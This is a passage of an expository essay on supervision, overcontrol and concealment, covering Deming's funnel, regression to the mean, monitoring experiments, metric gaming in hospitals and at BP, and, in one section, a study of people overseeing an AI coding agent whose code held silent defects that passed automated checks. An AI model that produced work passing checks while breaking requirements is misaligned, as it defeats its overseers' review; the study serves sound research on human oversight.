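
Supervisors also have to choose how to respond when something goes wrong. A branch manager who learns of a bad loan can leave the loan officer alone, change her instructions or take over her decisions. Some intervention is useful, but beyond a certain point it becomes overcontrol. In one simple case, that point can be calculated.

### Deming's funnel

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work on manufacturing quality, used a funnel to show what happens when people react to chance. He credited the idea to another statistician, Lloyd Nelson. As the Deming Institute describes it, a person drops a marble through a funnel onto a sheet of paper, trying to make it stop as close as possible to a target. The marble rolls a little after it lands, so it usually misses even when the funnel is directly over the target.

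The person can leave the funnel where it is or move it after every drop to make up for the last miss. If the marble stops 3 centimetres to the left of the target, he moves the funnel 3 centimetres to the right. This makes the results worse, even though it sounds sensible. Quality America's *Tampering Effects and Diagnosis* lists it as the second of Deming's four rules for the funnel.

To see why, let *e*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>2</sub>, *e*<sub>3</sub>, … be the chance errors on successive drops. They are independent, with mean zero and variance *V*. If the funnel stays over the target, each marble misses the target by its own error, so the variance of the results is *V*.

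Now suppose the person moves the funnel each time. The first marble stops at *e*<sub>1</sub>, so he moves the funnel to −*e*<sub>1</sub>. The second stops at *e*<sub>2</sub> − *e*<sub>1</sub>. He moves the funnel back by that amount, which puts it at −*e*<sub>2</sub>, and the third marble stops at *e*<sub>3</sub> − *e*<sub>2</sub>. Every later result follows the same pattern:

*x*<sub>k</sub> = *e*<sub>k</sub> − *e*<sub>k−1</sub>

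Each result includes the new error minus the previous one. The variances of independent errors add even when one error is subtracted from the other, so each result has a variance of *V* + *V* = 2*V*.

Suppose a machine fills bags with 1,000 grams of flour, and the weights have a standard deviation of 10 grams. If a supervisor resets the machine after every bag to offset that bag's error, the variance doubles and the standard deviation rises to about 14 grams. If the errors follow a bell curve and the mill rejects bags more than 20 grams off target, rejections rise from about 46 per thousand to about 157, even though the machine is no worse than before.

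A supervisor who corrects only a fraction *g* of each miss does less damage, and the variance settles at 2*V*/(2 − *g*). The standard deviation is about 11.5 grams if he corrects half of each miss and about 10.5 if he corrects a fifth, and on a stable machine it is lowest if he corrects nothing.

Other rules do even more harm, such as placing the funnel wherever the last marble stopped. The errors then accumulate, and Reshef notes in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* that the results get further and further from the target. A manager who tells staff to copy whatever they did last time follows a similar rule.

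A stable process can still produce too many faults. The Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* quotes Deming's view that changing such a process because of one faulty item or mistake is tampering. The remedy is to reduce the variation. In the institute's demonstration, a team made a catapult's shots more consistent by keeping it still and launching the same way each time, instead of reacting to each shot.

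If every loan has an 8 percent chance of default, about one in ten batches of 100 loans will contain twelve or more defaults by chance alone. A manager who tightens the lending rules after each bad batch and loosens them after each good one is like an operator who keeps resetting a stable machine. The results will then vary with the rules as well as with chance.

### When a process really drifts

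The funnel calculation assumes that only the chance errors change. In *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, Macgregor (1990) objected that this is rarely true in the continuous process industries, where engineers had used active control with excellent results for decades.

Suppose the flour machine's setting also drifts by a random step between bags, with a standard deviation of 2 grams. If nobody corrects the machine, the steps accumulate, and the variance after 100 bags is 100 + 100 × 4 = 500, a standard deviation of about 22 grams. Correcting the full miss after each bag keeps the variance at 2 × 100 + 4 = 204, a standard deviation of about 14 grams. Correcting a fifth of each miss lowers the standard deviation to about 11 grams, close to the lowest possible with any fixed fraction.

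Full resets therefore help when a machine is drifting and do harm when it is stable, although a smaller correction works better. The branch manager does not know which situation he is in. An officer's standards may slip, or a recession may make her borrowers riskier. One batch with twelve defaults is weak evidence of either change. Three such batches in a row would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times, so they would give him good reason to investigate.

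### Why reprimands seem to work

Experience often teaches managers to overreact. In a 1974 passage that ScienceBlog quotes, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a discussion with experienced flight instructors. The instructors had noticed that trainees they praised for a very smooth landing usually did worse next time, while trainees they criticised harshly for a rough one usually improved. They concluded that criticism helped and praise did harm.

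Duke University's *The Regression Effect* explains why the conclusion does not follow. A landing depends partly on skill and partly on luck. An unusually bad one probably involved bad luck, which is unlikely to be repeated, so the next landing tends to be closer to the trainee's average whatever the instructor says. For the same reason, a worse landing tends to follow an unusually good one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

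Suppose that neither reprimands nor praise affect the loan officer's results. If her manager reprimands her whenever a batch of a hundred loans contains twelve or more defaults, her next batch will have fewer than twelve about 90 percent of the time. If he praises her whenever a batch has four or fewer, the next will have more than four about 91 percent of the time. A manager who kept careful records for twenty years could wrongly become very confident that reprimands work and praise backfires.

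Paul Schaffner tested whether people draw this conclusion in *Specious Learning About Reward and Punishment* (1985). Participants acted as a teacher trying to get a boy to school by 8.30. Each day a computer showed them his arrival time, between 8.20 and 8.40, and they could praise him, reprimand him or do nothing. Schaffner had chosen the times at random in advance, so their responses could not affect when he arrived. Even so, 70 percent concluded that reprimands had worked better than praise.

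Notz, Boschman and Bruning (2001) found weaker support in *Punishment Without Cause*, a field experiment on leaders whose subordinates' performance was entirely random. Leaders who believed their subordinates had high ability punished them more over time and rewarded them about as much as before. Leaders who believed their subordinates had low ability seemed to reduce rewards and leave punishment unchanged, but that pattern could have been due to chance. The lesson leaders drew from random results therefore seems to depend on their existing beliefs.

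The threat of punishment can still reduce theft, as the randomised audits in Indonesia and Brazil showed. Those studies avoided the illusion by comparing similar places with and without the threat. A bank could do the same by reprimanding a random half of the officers who had a bad batch. If both halves then improved equally, the reprimands made no difference.

The manager also gets little feedback when he intervenes too much, because he never finds out which of the loans he blocked would have been repaid. After a default, outcome bias may make him think he should have intervened earlier.

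### Watching one worker more closely

Close supervision can also reduce a supervisor's trust in someone who has done nothing wrong. The psychologist Lloyd Strickland showed this in *Surveillance and Trust* (1958). *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018) describes his experiment. Each participant played a supervisor with two fictitious subordinates, who did similar tasks with similar results, but monitored one more often than the other. Participants then trusted the closely watched worker less, and when they could choose whom to monitor, they kept watching him more.

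The experiment's design determined which of the two employees was watched more closely, so the difference in surveillance was not evidence about either of them. Yet a supervisor may assume that the closely watched employee does good work only because he is being watched, while the other employee's good work seems to show that she is honest. The closer surveillance also deprived the first employee of chances to show that he could be trusted, which may explain why it continued.

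The opposite mistake is also possible. Schweitzer and his co-authors ran trust games in which players could win real money. In their first study, 182 people played in pairs over many rounds. One player started each round with five points and could pass any number of them to the other. The researchers quadrupled the points passed, and the second player decided how many to return. The first player saw how many came back during monitored rounds, but did not find out about the other rounds until the end of the experiment.

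Across the four studies, players returned more when they knew they would be monitored and exploited their partners when they knew nobody would see. Their partners mistook good behaviour in monitored rounds for a sign of good character and trusted them too readily in unmonitored rounds. Monitoring therefore increased trust, whereas in Strickland's experiment it reduced trust.

One possible reason for the contrast is that Strickland's participants compared two workers, which may have drawn their attention to how closely they had watched each one, while the players in the trust games dealt with only one partner. Either way, work done under announced surveillance is poor evidence of how somebody behaves when nobody is looking. A supervisor would learn more from unannounced checks on a random sample, and could make fewer of them if the results were good.

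### What control costs in effort

Supervision may also make people work less hard. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) by having one participant act as a worker and another as a manager. The manager first chose whether to require a minimum contribution or leave the worker free to give nothing. The worker, who had 120 points, then decided how many to give up, and the manager received two points for each one.

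A purely selfish worker would give nothing when free to choose and only the minimum when the manager imposed one, so imposing a minimum would always help the manager. Many workers did not behave this way. With a minimum of 5 points, workers gave an average of about 12 when the manager imposed it and 25 when the manager did not. With a minimum of 10, the averages were about 17.5 and 23. Only a minimum of 20 helped the manager, raising the average from about 17 to 25.

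Most managers in the experiment left their workers free, so it is not evidence that managers generally control too much. It does show that a manager can lose by imposing a weak rule. The rule stops a few people from giving nothing, but others seem to resent it and give less than they otherwise would.

Later experiments found smaller losses. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the versions with 5-point and 10-point minimums four times, using 476 participants. Some workers again gave less when controlled, but the effect was mostly small, and managers with little trust in their workers earned the most. These results largely conflicted with the original ones. A branch manager therefore can't assume that an extra check will reduce an officer's effort by more than the check is worth.

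How people respond to a control may depend more on the reason for it than on the control itself. In *Legitimacy of Control* (2011), Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found that a requirement reduced voluntary effort less when it was not aimed at one person, or when it protected the worker's own property. A bank that requires second signatures on all large loans may therefore cause less resentment than a manager who demands them from one officer.

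A newer experiment, reported in *(De)motivational effects of feeling (dis)trusted* (Abraham and Krcal, 2026), separates workers' reactions to a manager's choice from the choice's practical effects. Two workers had unequal responsibility for a manager's earnings. Either the manager or a random device decided who had more, and the decision did not affect the workers' wages. Workers with less responsibility put in less effort when the manager had decided than when chance had. Learning that the manager trusted them more had a smaller and less reliable positive effect. If this holds outside the laboratory, a manager who takes decisions away from an officer after one default may lose more effort from her than he gains from the colleague he promotes.

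### When a machine does the work

Overriding a forecasting program can make forecasts less accurate, even though it doesn't lower the program's morale. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, tested how people react to a program's mistakes. In some of the experiments, participants and a statistical model both predicted how well business students had performed, using details from the students' applications. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some saw a human's forecasts, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their bonuses would depend on the model or on a human forecaster.

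People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar or larger errors. No forecaster could predict the results perfectly, so some mistakes were not a good reason to switch to a forecaster that made worse ones. A manager would make a similar mistake by replacing a good loan officer with a worse one after a few unavoidable defaults.

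Later research found that people do not reject algorithms in general. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, 2019), people often gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person, although experts gave algorithmic advice less weight. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger and colleagues, 2021) helps reconcile the results. Participants relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers, but differently after seeing both make mistakes. Showing participants that an adviser could learn offset the effect of seeing it err.

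In 2018, Dietvorst and his colleagues reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing small adjustments may reduce accuracy, but by much less than abandoning the algorithm would.

In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Each month, a computer forecast the demand for products, and staff could then change the figures. Their changes improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies, so a general rule against overriding the computer would have been a mistake.

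Large adjustments tended to improve the forecasts more, while small ones often made them worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that staff were too optimistic about sales.

Deming's funnel may explain the difference between large and small changes. Planners probably make large changes when they have information missing from the computer's data, such as a promotion planned for next month. A planner who raises a forecast by 3 percent because last month's was slightly low may be reacting to chance. This is an interpretation, because the records do not show what planners were thinking. It suggests that companies should let staff override a forecast only when they can name an event missing from the computer's data.

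People may keep intervening even when the results are poor. In *Stability in the Inefficient Use of Forecasting Systems* (2021), Fildes and Paul Goodwin followed a pharmaceutical company for 15 years. Its managers believed they were making extensive use of an advanced forecasting program, but people had overridden it for most forecasts. The changes took considerable effort and often made the forecasts less accurate. A study of one company can't establish how common this is, but the example is striking because forecasters, unlike bank managers who overrule loan decisions, eventually find out how accurate the forecasts would have been without their changes.

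### How much of this is fear of blame?

A branch manager who fears blame has much the same incentives as the loan officer below him, so the threshold model predicts that he will overrule too many approvals. There is very little evidence for this prediction. None of these studies compared supervisors who could be blamed for an agent's mistakes with similar supervisors who could not. Several found too much intervention where fear of blame is an unlikely cause. Dietvorst's participants reduced their own expected bonuses when they rejected the better model. Schaffner's participants misread random arrival times in an exercise that could not damage their careers. Misunderstanding chance seems to be enough to cause too much intervention, and fear may or may not add to it.

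Fear of blame could even make supervisors intervene less. A manager who overrules an officer becomes responsible for the decision, but if he leaves it to her, he can blame her if it goes wrong. Weaver argued that politicians sometimes avoid blame by passing decisions to others, and a manager could do the same. The effect probably depends on whether head office is more likely to question him for failing to step in or for interfering.

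An experiment could separate these explanations by giving managers the same loan files, with known results, and telling a random half that they would be held responsible for any loan they let through that defaulted. The researchers would have to count the good loans the managers blocked as well as the bad ones.

### People who oversee AI agents

Supervisors can intervene too much when a fault is visible and too little when it is hidden. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who supervised an AI coding agent. Each participant completed six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the researchers arranged for the code to be correct in one task, fail visibly in another and contain a silent defect in the third.

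The visible failure made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained the problem. Code with a silent defect passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. A participant could discover this by entering a charge and an equal refund and noticing that the balance was not zero. The instructions had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

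Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with available results. In 65 of the 71 cases, including most of the failures, they did more than run the required check, but often they only repeated the example they had been given or asked the AI agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant.

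Participants also judged their own success poorly. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to resolve a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent on a task was a better indicator of success. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although they may have taken longer partly because they had found something to fix.

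Participants resolved 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the next, after the researchers had shown them the results for their code. They did not make additional checks more often, but more of their checks concerned what the code was supposed to do. One participant said that learning of a failure had made him suspect a trap. This suggests that telling supervisors about errors they missed could make them more attentive to such errors, but every participant saw results, so practice may explain the improvement.

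A visible failure had no clear overall effect on whether participants resolved silent defects. They resolved about 40 percent whether the defects came before or after the failure in the same round. How soon a defect followed the failure seemed to matter more. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after the failure, and 1 of the 11 that came after an intervening correct task.

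People may therefore look more closely after a fault they can see and relax as soon as something goes right. Interviews with 12 other AI users fit this explanation. One said that a made-up citation had "snapped me out of it", and another said they stopped paying attention once a system seemed to be doing a good job. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the finding suggestive because the 11 cases came from only six people.

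Fading attention does not fully explain the result. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure resolved it 39 percent of the time. If these six people's attention had only returned to normal after a correct task, they should have resolved about four of the 11 defects, but they resolved one. A success after a failure may make people less careful than they were at the start, perhaps because they assume that the AI agent's problems are over. Or these six people may have been unusually bad at finding defects.

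## Are mistakes hidden and records managed?

People who fear blame may hide a fault on purpose, whereas nobody was trying to hide the silent defects in the AI coding agent's work. A loan officer who has approved a bad loan can keep quiet about it, or accept only applicants who look certain to repay from then on. She can also change what the file shows, for example by giving the borrower a new repayment date so that the loan no longer counts as overdue. Any of these would improve the bank's figures, but they do different kinds of harm, and researchers need different evidence to detect them.

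### A game about admitting mistakes

Concealment is hard to study at work because researchers can't count mistakes that stay hidden. In a laboratory, a computer can record every mistake, whether or not anyone admits it. Sloof, Tait and van de Ven (2026) did this in *The Honesty Penalty*, using a game in which 264 participants played in teams of one manager and two workers.

Each worker solved quick puzzles, such as naming the colour of a word's ink when the word named a different colour. The puzzles looked easy, but workers made a mistake in 51 percent of rounds. Each worker learned privately from the computer whether she had made a mistake. If she had, she could disclose it to the team or hide it.

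The manager then chose between two projects. The safe one paid each team member €4. If the ambitious one succeeded, it paid each of them €10 in half of the rounds and €20 in the other half. If it failed, it paid each of them €2. It always failed if either worker had made a mistake, and it failed one time in five even if neither had. A worker who hid a mistake could therefore hope that the manager would blame the failure on bad luck. At the end of the round, the manager could deduct up to €2 in total from the two workers' earnings, at no cost to himself.

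Workers hid 34 percent of their mistakes, even though disclosure helped everyone on the team. Managers chose the safe project about 95 percent of the time after a worker disclosed a mistake, and the ambitious one about as often when nobody did. Before deductions, members earned an average of €3.88 in teams that disclosed a mistake and €2.17 in teams that hid one.

### Blame and credit for honesty

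Sloof and colleagues modelled each worker's punishment as blame for the loss minus credit for honesty:

*punishment* = *w*<sub>b</sub> · *b* · *L* − *w*<sub>h</sub> · *h* · *G*

Here *L* is how much less the ambitious project pays when it fails than when it succeeds, and *G* is what the team gains if a warning leads the manager to choose the safe project. The worker's share of the blame is *b*, and her share of the credit is *h*. The weights *w*<sub>b</sub> and *w*<sub>h</sub> are how much the manager cares about blame and credit. He sets *b* to the chance that she alone made a mistake plus half the chance that both workers did.

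Suppose workers make a mistake half the time and disclose two-thirds of their mistakes. One worker discloses a mistake and her colleague says nothing. The manager should think there is a 25 percent chance that the colleague is hiding one too, so the worker who disclosed gets 87.5 percent of the blame and her colleague gets 12.5 percent. In the €10 version, *L* is €8 and *G* is €2. If both weights are 0.1, the manager deducts 50 cents from the worker who disclosed and 10 cents from her colleague. If both had kept quiet and the project had failed, he would have suspected them equally and deducted about 32 cents from each.

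Speaking up therefore costs her 18 cents and saves her colleague 22. The team loses slightly less when she does, so a manager who looked only at the team's total might believe he was rewarding honesty.

Managers in the experiment behaved much like this. On average they deducted 54 cents from a worker who alone disclosed a mistake, and 9 cents from a worker who hid a mistake while her colleague disclosed one. Their total deductions from the team were only 60 cents after a disclosure, compared with 84 cents when the ambitious project failed and nobody had disclosed anything. Overall, disclosing a mistake cost a worker 18 cents more in deductions than hiding it, a difference the researchers call an honesty penalty.

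The abstract concludes that workers left disclosure to each other, but the paper's data fit that explanation poorly. A worker who disclosed a mistake when her colleague stayed silent gained €2 from the better choice of project, far more than the honesty penalty. Staying silent would have earned her more only if she was at least 93 percent sure that her colleague would both make a mistake and disclose it. The true chance was about a third, and workers' own estimates were not much higher. In a second experiment, workers who expected others to disclose their mistakes were more likely to disclose their own, whereas free-riding would have made them less likely to.

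Sloof and colleagues suggest that workers may have wanted to look capable, even to strangers who would never learn their names. DFG's *The Microfoundations of Error Reporting*, a German research project, found that a blame culture increases negative emotions, which make people less likely to report errors.

### Larger losses did not lead to more hiding

The researchers had predicted that workers would hide more mistakes when the mistakes cost more. In the model, raising the prize from €10 to €20 raises *L* from €8 to €18. With the same weights as before, speaking up when a colleague stays silent then costs a worker about 66 cents instead of 18 cents. If people behaved this way, they would be most likely to hide the mistakes their organisation most needed to know about.

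A survey about an imaginary factory supported part of this prediction. It asked 243 people to imagine managing a mechanic who might make a servicing mistake. On a good day the factory earned $600 in one version and $10,000 in the other. If the mechanic admitted a mistake, the factory could still earn $400, but if he hid it, the machine broke down and the factory earned nothing. The participants then set his bonus, knowing that the average was $1,000. They gave a mechanic who admitted a mistake $874 in the low-profit version and $674 in the high-profit one. After a breakdown with no admission, they gave $408 and $377. Admitting a mistake therefore raised the bonus in both versions, but by $466 in the low-profit version and $297 in the high-profit one.

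The effect disappeared in the games played for real money. Workers hid 33 percent of their mistakes when success paid €10 and 35 percent when it paid €20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The €2 limit on deductions might have been too low to show the effect, so Sloof and colleagues ran a second experiment with 144 new participants. Success now paid €8 or €40, and managers could deduct up to €12. Workers hid 42 percent of their mistakes in the €8 rounds and 44 percent in the €40 rounds. The average honesty penalty was 17 cents, but this time it could have been due to chance.

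In the first experiment, some teams stayed together for ten rounds, which gave their managers time to build a reputation for leniency. Contrary to another prediction, workers in these teams disclosed no more of their mistakes than workers whose teams changed every round. Across both experiments, workers hid more of their mistakes with practice, from roughly 30 percent in the first round to 45 percent in the last.

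The results don't support the idea that people hide their costliest mistakes most. Managers may not have thought a mistake was more blameworthy when more money depended on it.

The experiments also cannot show how much of the hiding was due to punishment, because managers could punish workers in every version. Sixteen percent of managers never punished anyone, and their workers hid about as many mistakes as other workers did. But few of these managers kept the same team for ten rounds, so most of their workers had little chance to learn that their manager would not punish them.

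### Fear and futility

*To hide or not to hide?* (Baader, Bowen and colleagues, 2024) tested protection more directly. As Sloof and colleagues describe the experiment, workers could not tell whether a mistake was their own fault or caused by something outside their control, and managers could fire them. Baader and colleagues varied whether reports were anonymous and how likely the organisation was to act on them. Making reports anonymous and also making action more likely raised reporting by about 20 percentage points, and the organisation earned more.

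Making it safe to report mistakes and acting on the reports reinforced each other. An employee has little reason to report a mistake if her manager will ignore it, even when reporting is safe. She also has little reason to report it if she expects to lose her job for doing so, however quickly he would fix the problem. Protecting employees who report mistakes may therefore achieve less than an organisation hopes if it does nothing with the reports.

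### Unreported near misses at BP

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents, recommended that BP form an independent panel to examine safety at its five American refineries. BP did so and paid for the panel's work. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) interviewed workers and managers and surveyed the workforce.

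Many hourly workers at Texas City and Toledo, and a smaller number at Whiting, told the panel that people sometimes did not report incidents and near misses because they feared the consequences. Some also thought the refinery would do nothing about a report. Several Texas City managers admitted that workers had stopped raising concerns because they believed nothing they said mattered. Baader and colleagues studied the same two reasons for silence, fear and futility.

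The survey found large differences between refineries. The table shows the percentage of operators (the workers who run the equipment) who disagreed with two statements.

| Refinery | "The culture here encourages people to raise safety concerns" | "After an incident, management cares more about fixing hazards than about blame" |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | 1 | 7 |
| Carson | 8 | 16 |
| Whiting | 9 | 25 |
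| Texas City | 23 | 46 |
| Toledo | 30 | 50 |

*(Statements shortened.)*

Managers had a more favourable view than their staff. At Toledo, 50 percent of operators disagreed with the statement about blame, compared with 5 percent of operations managers. *Psychological safety and error reporting within Veterans Health Administration hospitals* (Derickson, Fishman and Osatuke, 2015) reports a similar gap between supervisors and frontline staff at American veterans' hospitals. A substantial minority of employees there said they would not report an error, mostly because they feared retaliation. Supervisors who rely on their own impressions are therefore likely to underestimate how much their staff keep from them.

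BP had a confidential hotline run by an outside company. It received two reports about process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks) from all of BP's American refineries in 2005, and four in the first nine months of 2006. Most of the hourly workers the panel interviewed had never heard of the hotline, and some of those who knew about it doubted that it was anonymous.

The panel did not investigate the explosion (Process Engineering, *BP to act on damning Texas City report*, 2007), so its findings do not show that fear of blame caused it. Its survey measured what workers believed, not how many mistakes they hid. Workers at Toledo also complained more than those at Cherry Point about staffing and management's priorities, so their answers about blame may partly reflect general discontent. A stronger test would compare the near misses that workers reported with those in the refineries'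 automatic records of pressure and temperature.

BP's figures could look good without anyone hiding anything. Until 2006, the performance contracts and bonus schemes at its American refineries mostly measured personal safety, for example by counting injuries at work. A refinery can prevent cuts and falls while its pipes corrode, and the panel concluded that the injury figures had little relation to the risk of a major accident.

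### Surgeons and the sickest patients

A surgeon can improve his record without hiding anything if he refuses the patients most likely to die. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart bypass operations. Statisticians adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who has examined a patient may see risks that the adjustment leaves out. If he refuses to operate and the patient dies, the death does not count towards his published rate.

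David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite looked for such refusals in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to compare the two states with others before and after publication began. They followed all elderly patients who had heart attacks as well as those who had bypass operations. If surgeons only refused more of the sickest patients, death rates after surgery would fall, but results for all heart attack patients would not improve, because surgeons cannot choose who has a heart attack.

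After publication began, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier relative to those in other states. Surgeons did more bypass operations, but the extra ones went mainly to healthier patients. Sicker heart attack patients fared worse, with more heart failure and repeat heart attacks, and their care cost more. Patients and hospitals did become better matched, with more of the sickest patients going to teaching hospitals. The researchers still concluded that publication had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

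Doctors gave similar accounts. In a Pennsylvania survey that Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein published in 1996, 63 percent of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59 percent said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

In 1998, Eric Peterson and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about New York. They found that older New Yorkers became more likely to have a bypass after a heart attack and no more likely to leave the state for one. Between 1987 and 1992, the death rate within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33 percent among New York's Medicare patients, compared with 19 percent nationally. But that rate covers only people who had the operation, so it would also fall if surgeons turned away the sickest patients. Dranove and his colleagues also found a rise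 in operations, so that result does not contradict their conclusion.

Later research gives better reasons to doubt that publishing death rates did lasting harm. David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Mary Beth Landrum reported in 2004 that New York hospitals identified as having high death rates attracted fewer patients and then improved. Jonathan Kolstad found in 2013 that Pennsylvania surgeons responded about four times as strongly to learning how they compared with their peers as to the financial incentive to attract patients. Dranove and his colleagues had data only up to 1994, so they could not have seen improvements that took longer to appear.

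A 2012 study by Karen Joynt and colleagues examined angioplasty, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery without open surgery. In states that published results, 37.7 percent of Medicare patients with heart attacks received it, compared with 42.7 percent in nearby states that did not. Overall death rates among heart attack patients were similar in both groups. Doctors in the reporting states may have refused some patients who would not have benefited, or refusals may have harmed too few very sick patients to affect the overall rate. States also differ in other ways, so publication may not account for the whole gap.

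The evidence that published death rates make doctors more selective is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that this selectivity causes deaths is mixed. The most useful studies include patients who did not receive the procedure, but even these cannot show which individual refusals were mistakes.

### Patients who looked sicker on paper

New York's adjusted death rates also depended on which illnesses hospitals recorded for their patients. Recording more illnesses raised the number of deaths the formula predicted, which made the surgeon's results look better. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld reported in 1995 that the share of bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease had risen from about 7 percent in 1989 to about 17 percent in 1991.

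New York's bypass patients probably did not become that much sicker in two years, but the hospitals did not necessarily lie. Doctors may have left lung disease off the form until the records had consequences, then started recording it properly. In that case the newer records were more accurate, but comparing the adjusted death rates from the two years was still misleading.

Dranove and his colleagues avoided this problem because they measured patients' health mainly by the cost of their hospital care in the year before treatment, which surgeons could not change afterwards. This may explain why patients seemed healthier in this study but sicker on New York's own forms.

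### Waiting times in England

Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined a system with much stronger penalties in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). From 2001, the British government rated English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, from zero to three stars. The ratings depended heavily on waiting times. Chief executives of badly rated trusts could lose their jobs, and critics called the policy "targets and terror".

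Bevan and Hood found several signs that staff had managed the figures. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Some recorded many arrivals just before the eight-minute mark and very few just after it, although traffic should not produce such a sharp break. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. The services also differed on what counted as life-threatening, with some putting fewer than 10 percent of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50 percent.

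Hospital emergency departments had to treat, admit or discharge patients within four hours. Some left patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four hours did not start until the patients came in. Hospitals had also altered records before the star ratings existed. In 2001, the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, reported that nine trusts had improperly changed their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.

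In the most harmful example, Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients partly by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its clinical director told a parliamentary committee that at least 25 patients had lost vision over two years as a result. The hospital could have done this without falsifying any of its reported waits for new patients. People discovered the harm only because staff had filled in incident forms, and the true number of patients harmed may have been higher.

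But waiting times did fall. In official figures, the share of emergency patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004. These figures probably understated waits, because in a patient survey for 2004–05 only about 77 percent said they had stayed less than four hours, compared with about 96 percent in the official figures. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

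Comparisons with Scotland, which did not threaten its hospital managers in the same way, provide better evidence. In 2010, Carol Propper and colleagues found that the English targets had shortened waits for planned hospital treatment. They did not find that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored work or that patients left hospital in worse health. The study measured hospitals in general, so it could have missed harm in a single clinic like the one in Bristol.

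Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye later studied the emergency target by examining the cluster of patients who left just before four hours. They estimated that the target cut these patients' waits by about 19 minutes and their death rate by about 14 percent. Hospitals also admitted more patients, which cost money. The estimates depend on assumptions about how long patients would have stayed without the target. Still, hospitals can misrecord a waiting time much more easily than they can hide a death, so the fall in deaths is hard to dismiss as gaming.

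Some English hospitals and ambulance services manipulated their figures, and some neglected patients whose waits did not count, but the targets still made many patients better off. A manipulated record does not prove that the work got worse, but it does mean that someone has to check the work in another way. Bevan and Hood recommended making targets less predictable and auditing the data more thoroughly. Better data audits would not have exposed any Indian loan officers who lent to failing borrowers to postpone a default, because their records would have been accurate.

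### Workers who hid better methods

People also hide things that would help their employer. Ethan Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) documents this at a huge mobile phone factory in southern China. The factory had open floors, so managers could easily watch the production lines. Bernstein had three Chinese-born students work on the lines without revealing that they were researchers.

The students learned that experienced workers had found faster ways to do their jobs and taught them to newcomers. When a manager approached, everyone switched back to the official method, because they did not want to spend time explaining a change that might get them reprimanded. As a result, managers often saw slower work than usual and thought it was normal.

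Bernstein then put curtains around four randomly chosen production lines out of 32 and followed the lines for about five months. The curtained lines increased their hourly output of defect-free products by 10 to 15 percent relative to the others. Behind the curtains, workers could use their own methods openly, adjust them together and swap tasks when someone fell behind.

The factory had been losing output because workers slowed down when managers came near and managers never learned about the better methods. Workers hid useful changes as well as careless ones because a rule against departing from procedure made both equally risky for them. Surveillance meant to reveal faults can therefore reduce what a supervisor knows about good work.

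The experiment does not show that secrecy alone raised output. The curtains also reduced distractions, and workers may have tried harder because they felt special or became closer as a team. Four lines in one factory are too few to estimate how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Managers also kept some oversight after the curtains went up. They could no longer see how people worked, but they could still count what each line produced and how many products failed inspection. Leaving the method to the workers was therefore fairly safe, because a bad shortcut would usually have lowered output or caused more failed inspections. These counts would not have revealed a phone part that passed inspection but failed a year later. In a refinery, a hidden shortcut can work every day for years before it contributes to an explosion, so managers there cannot rely on output figures to judge which hidden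 methods are improvements.

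## Do machine checks and recommendations improve human decisions or shift their errors?

In most jobs, nobody can list all the decisions that were wrong. Researchers can get closer to a full list in professional sport because cameras record where almost every ball goes, which reveals mistakes that nobody noticed as well as those that were disputed. Tennis and baseball have also let machines overturn their officials, so researchers can see how people behave when a machine may expose their errors.

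A review, such as a check on a tennis official's call, comes after a decision and can reverse it. A recommendation, such as software marking a suspicious spot on a scan, comes before the decision, and the doctor can ignore it. Both can correct mistakes and change how serious the consequences are for the person who makes them.

### How a tennis challenge works

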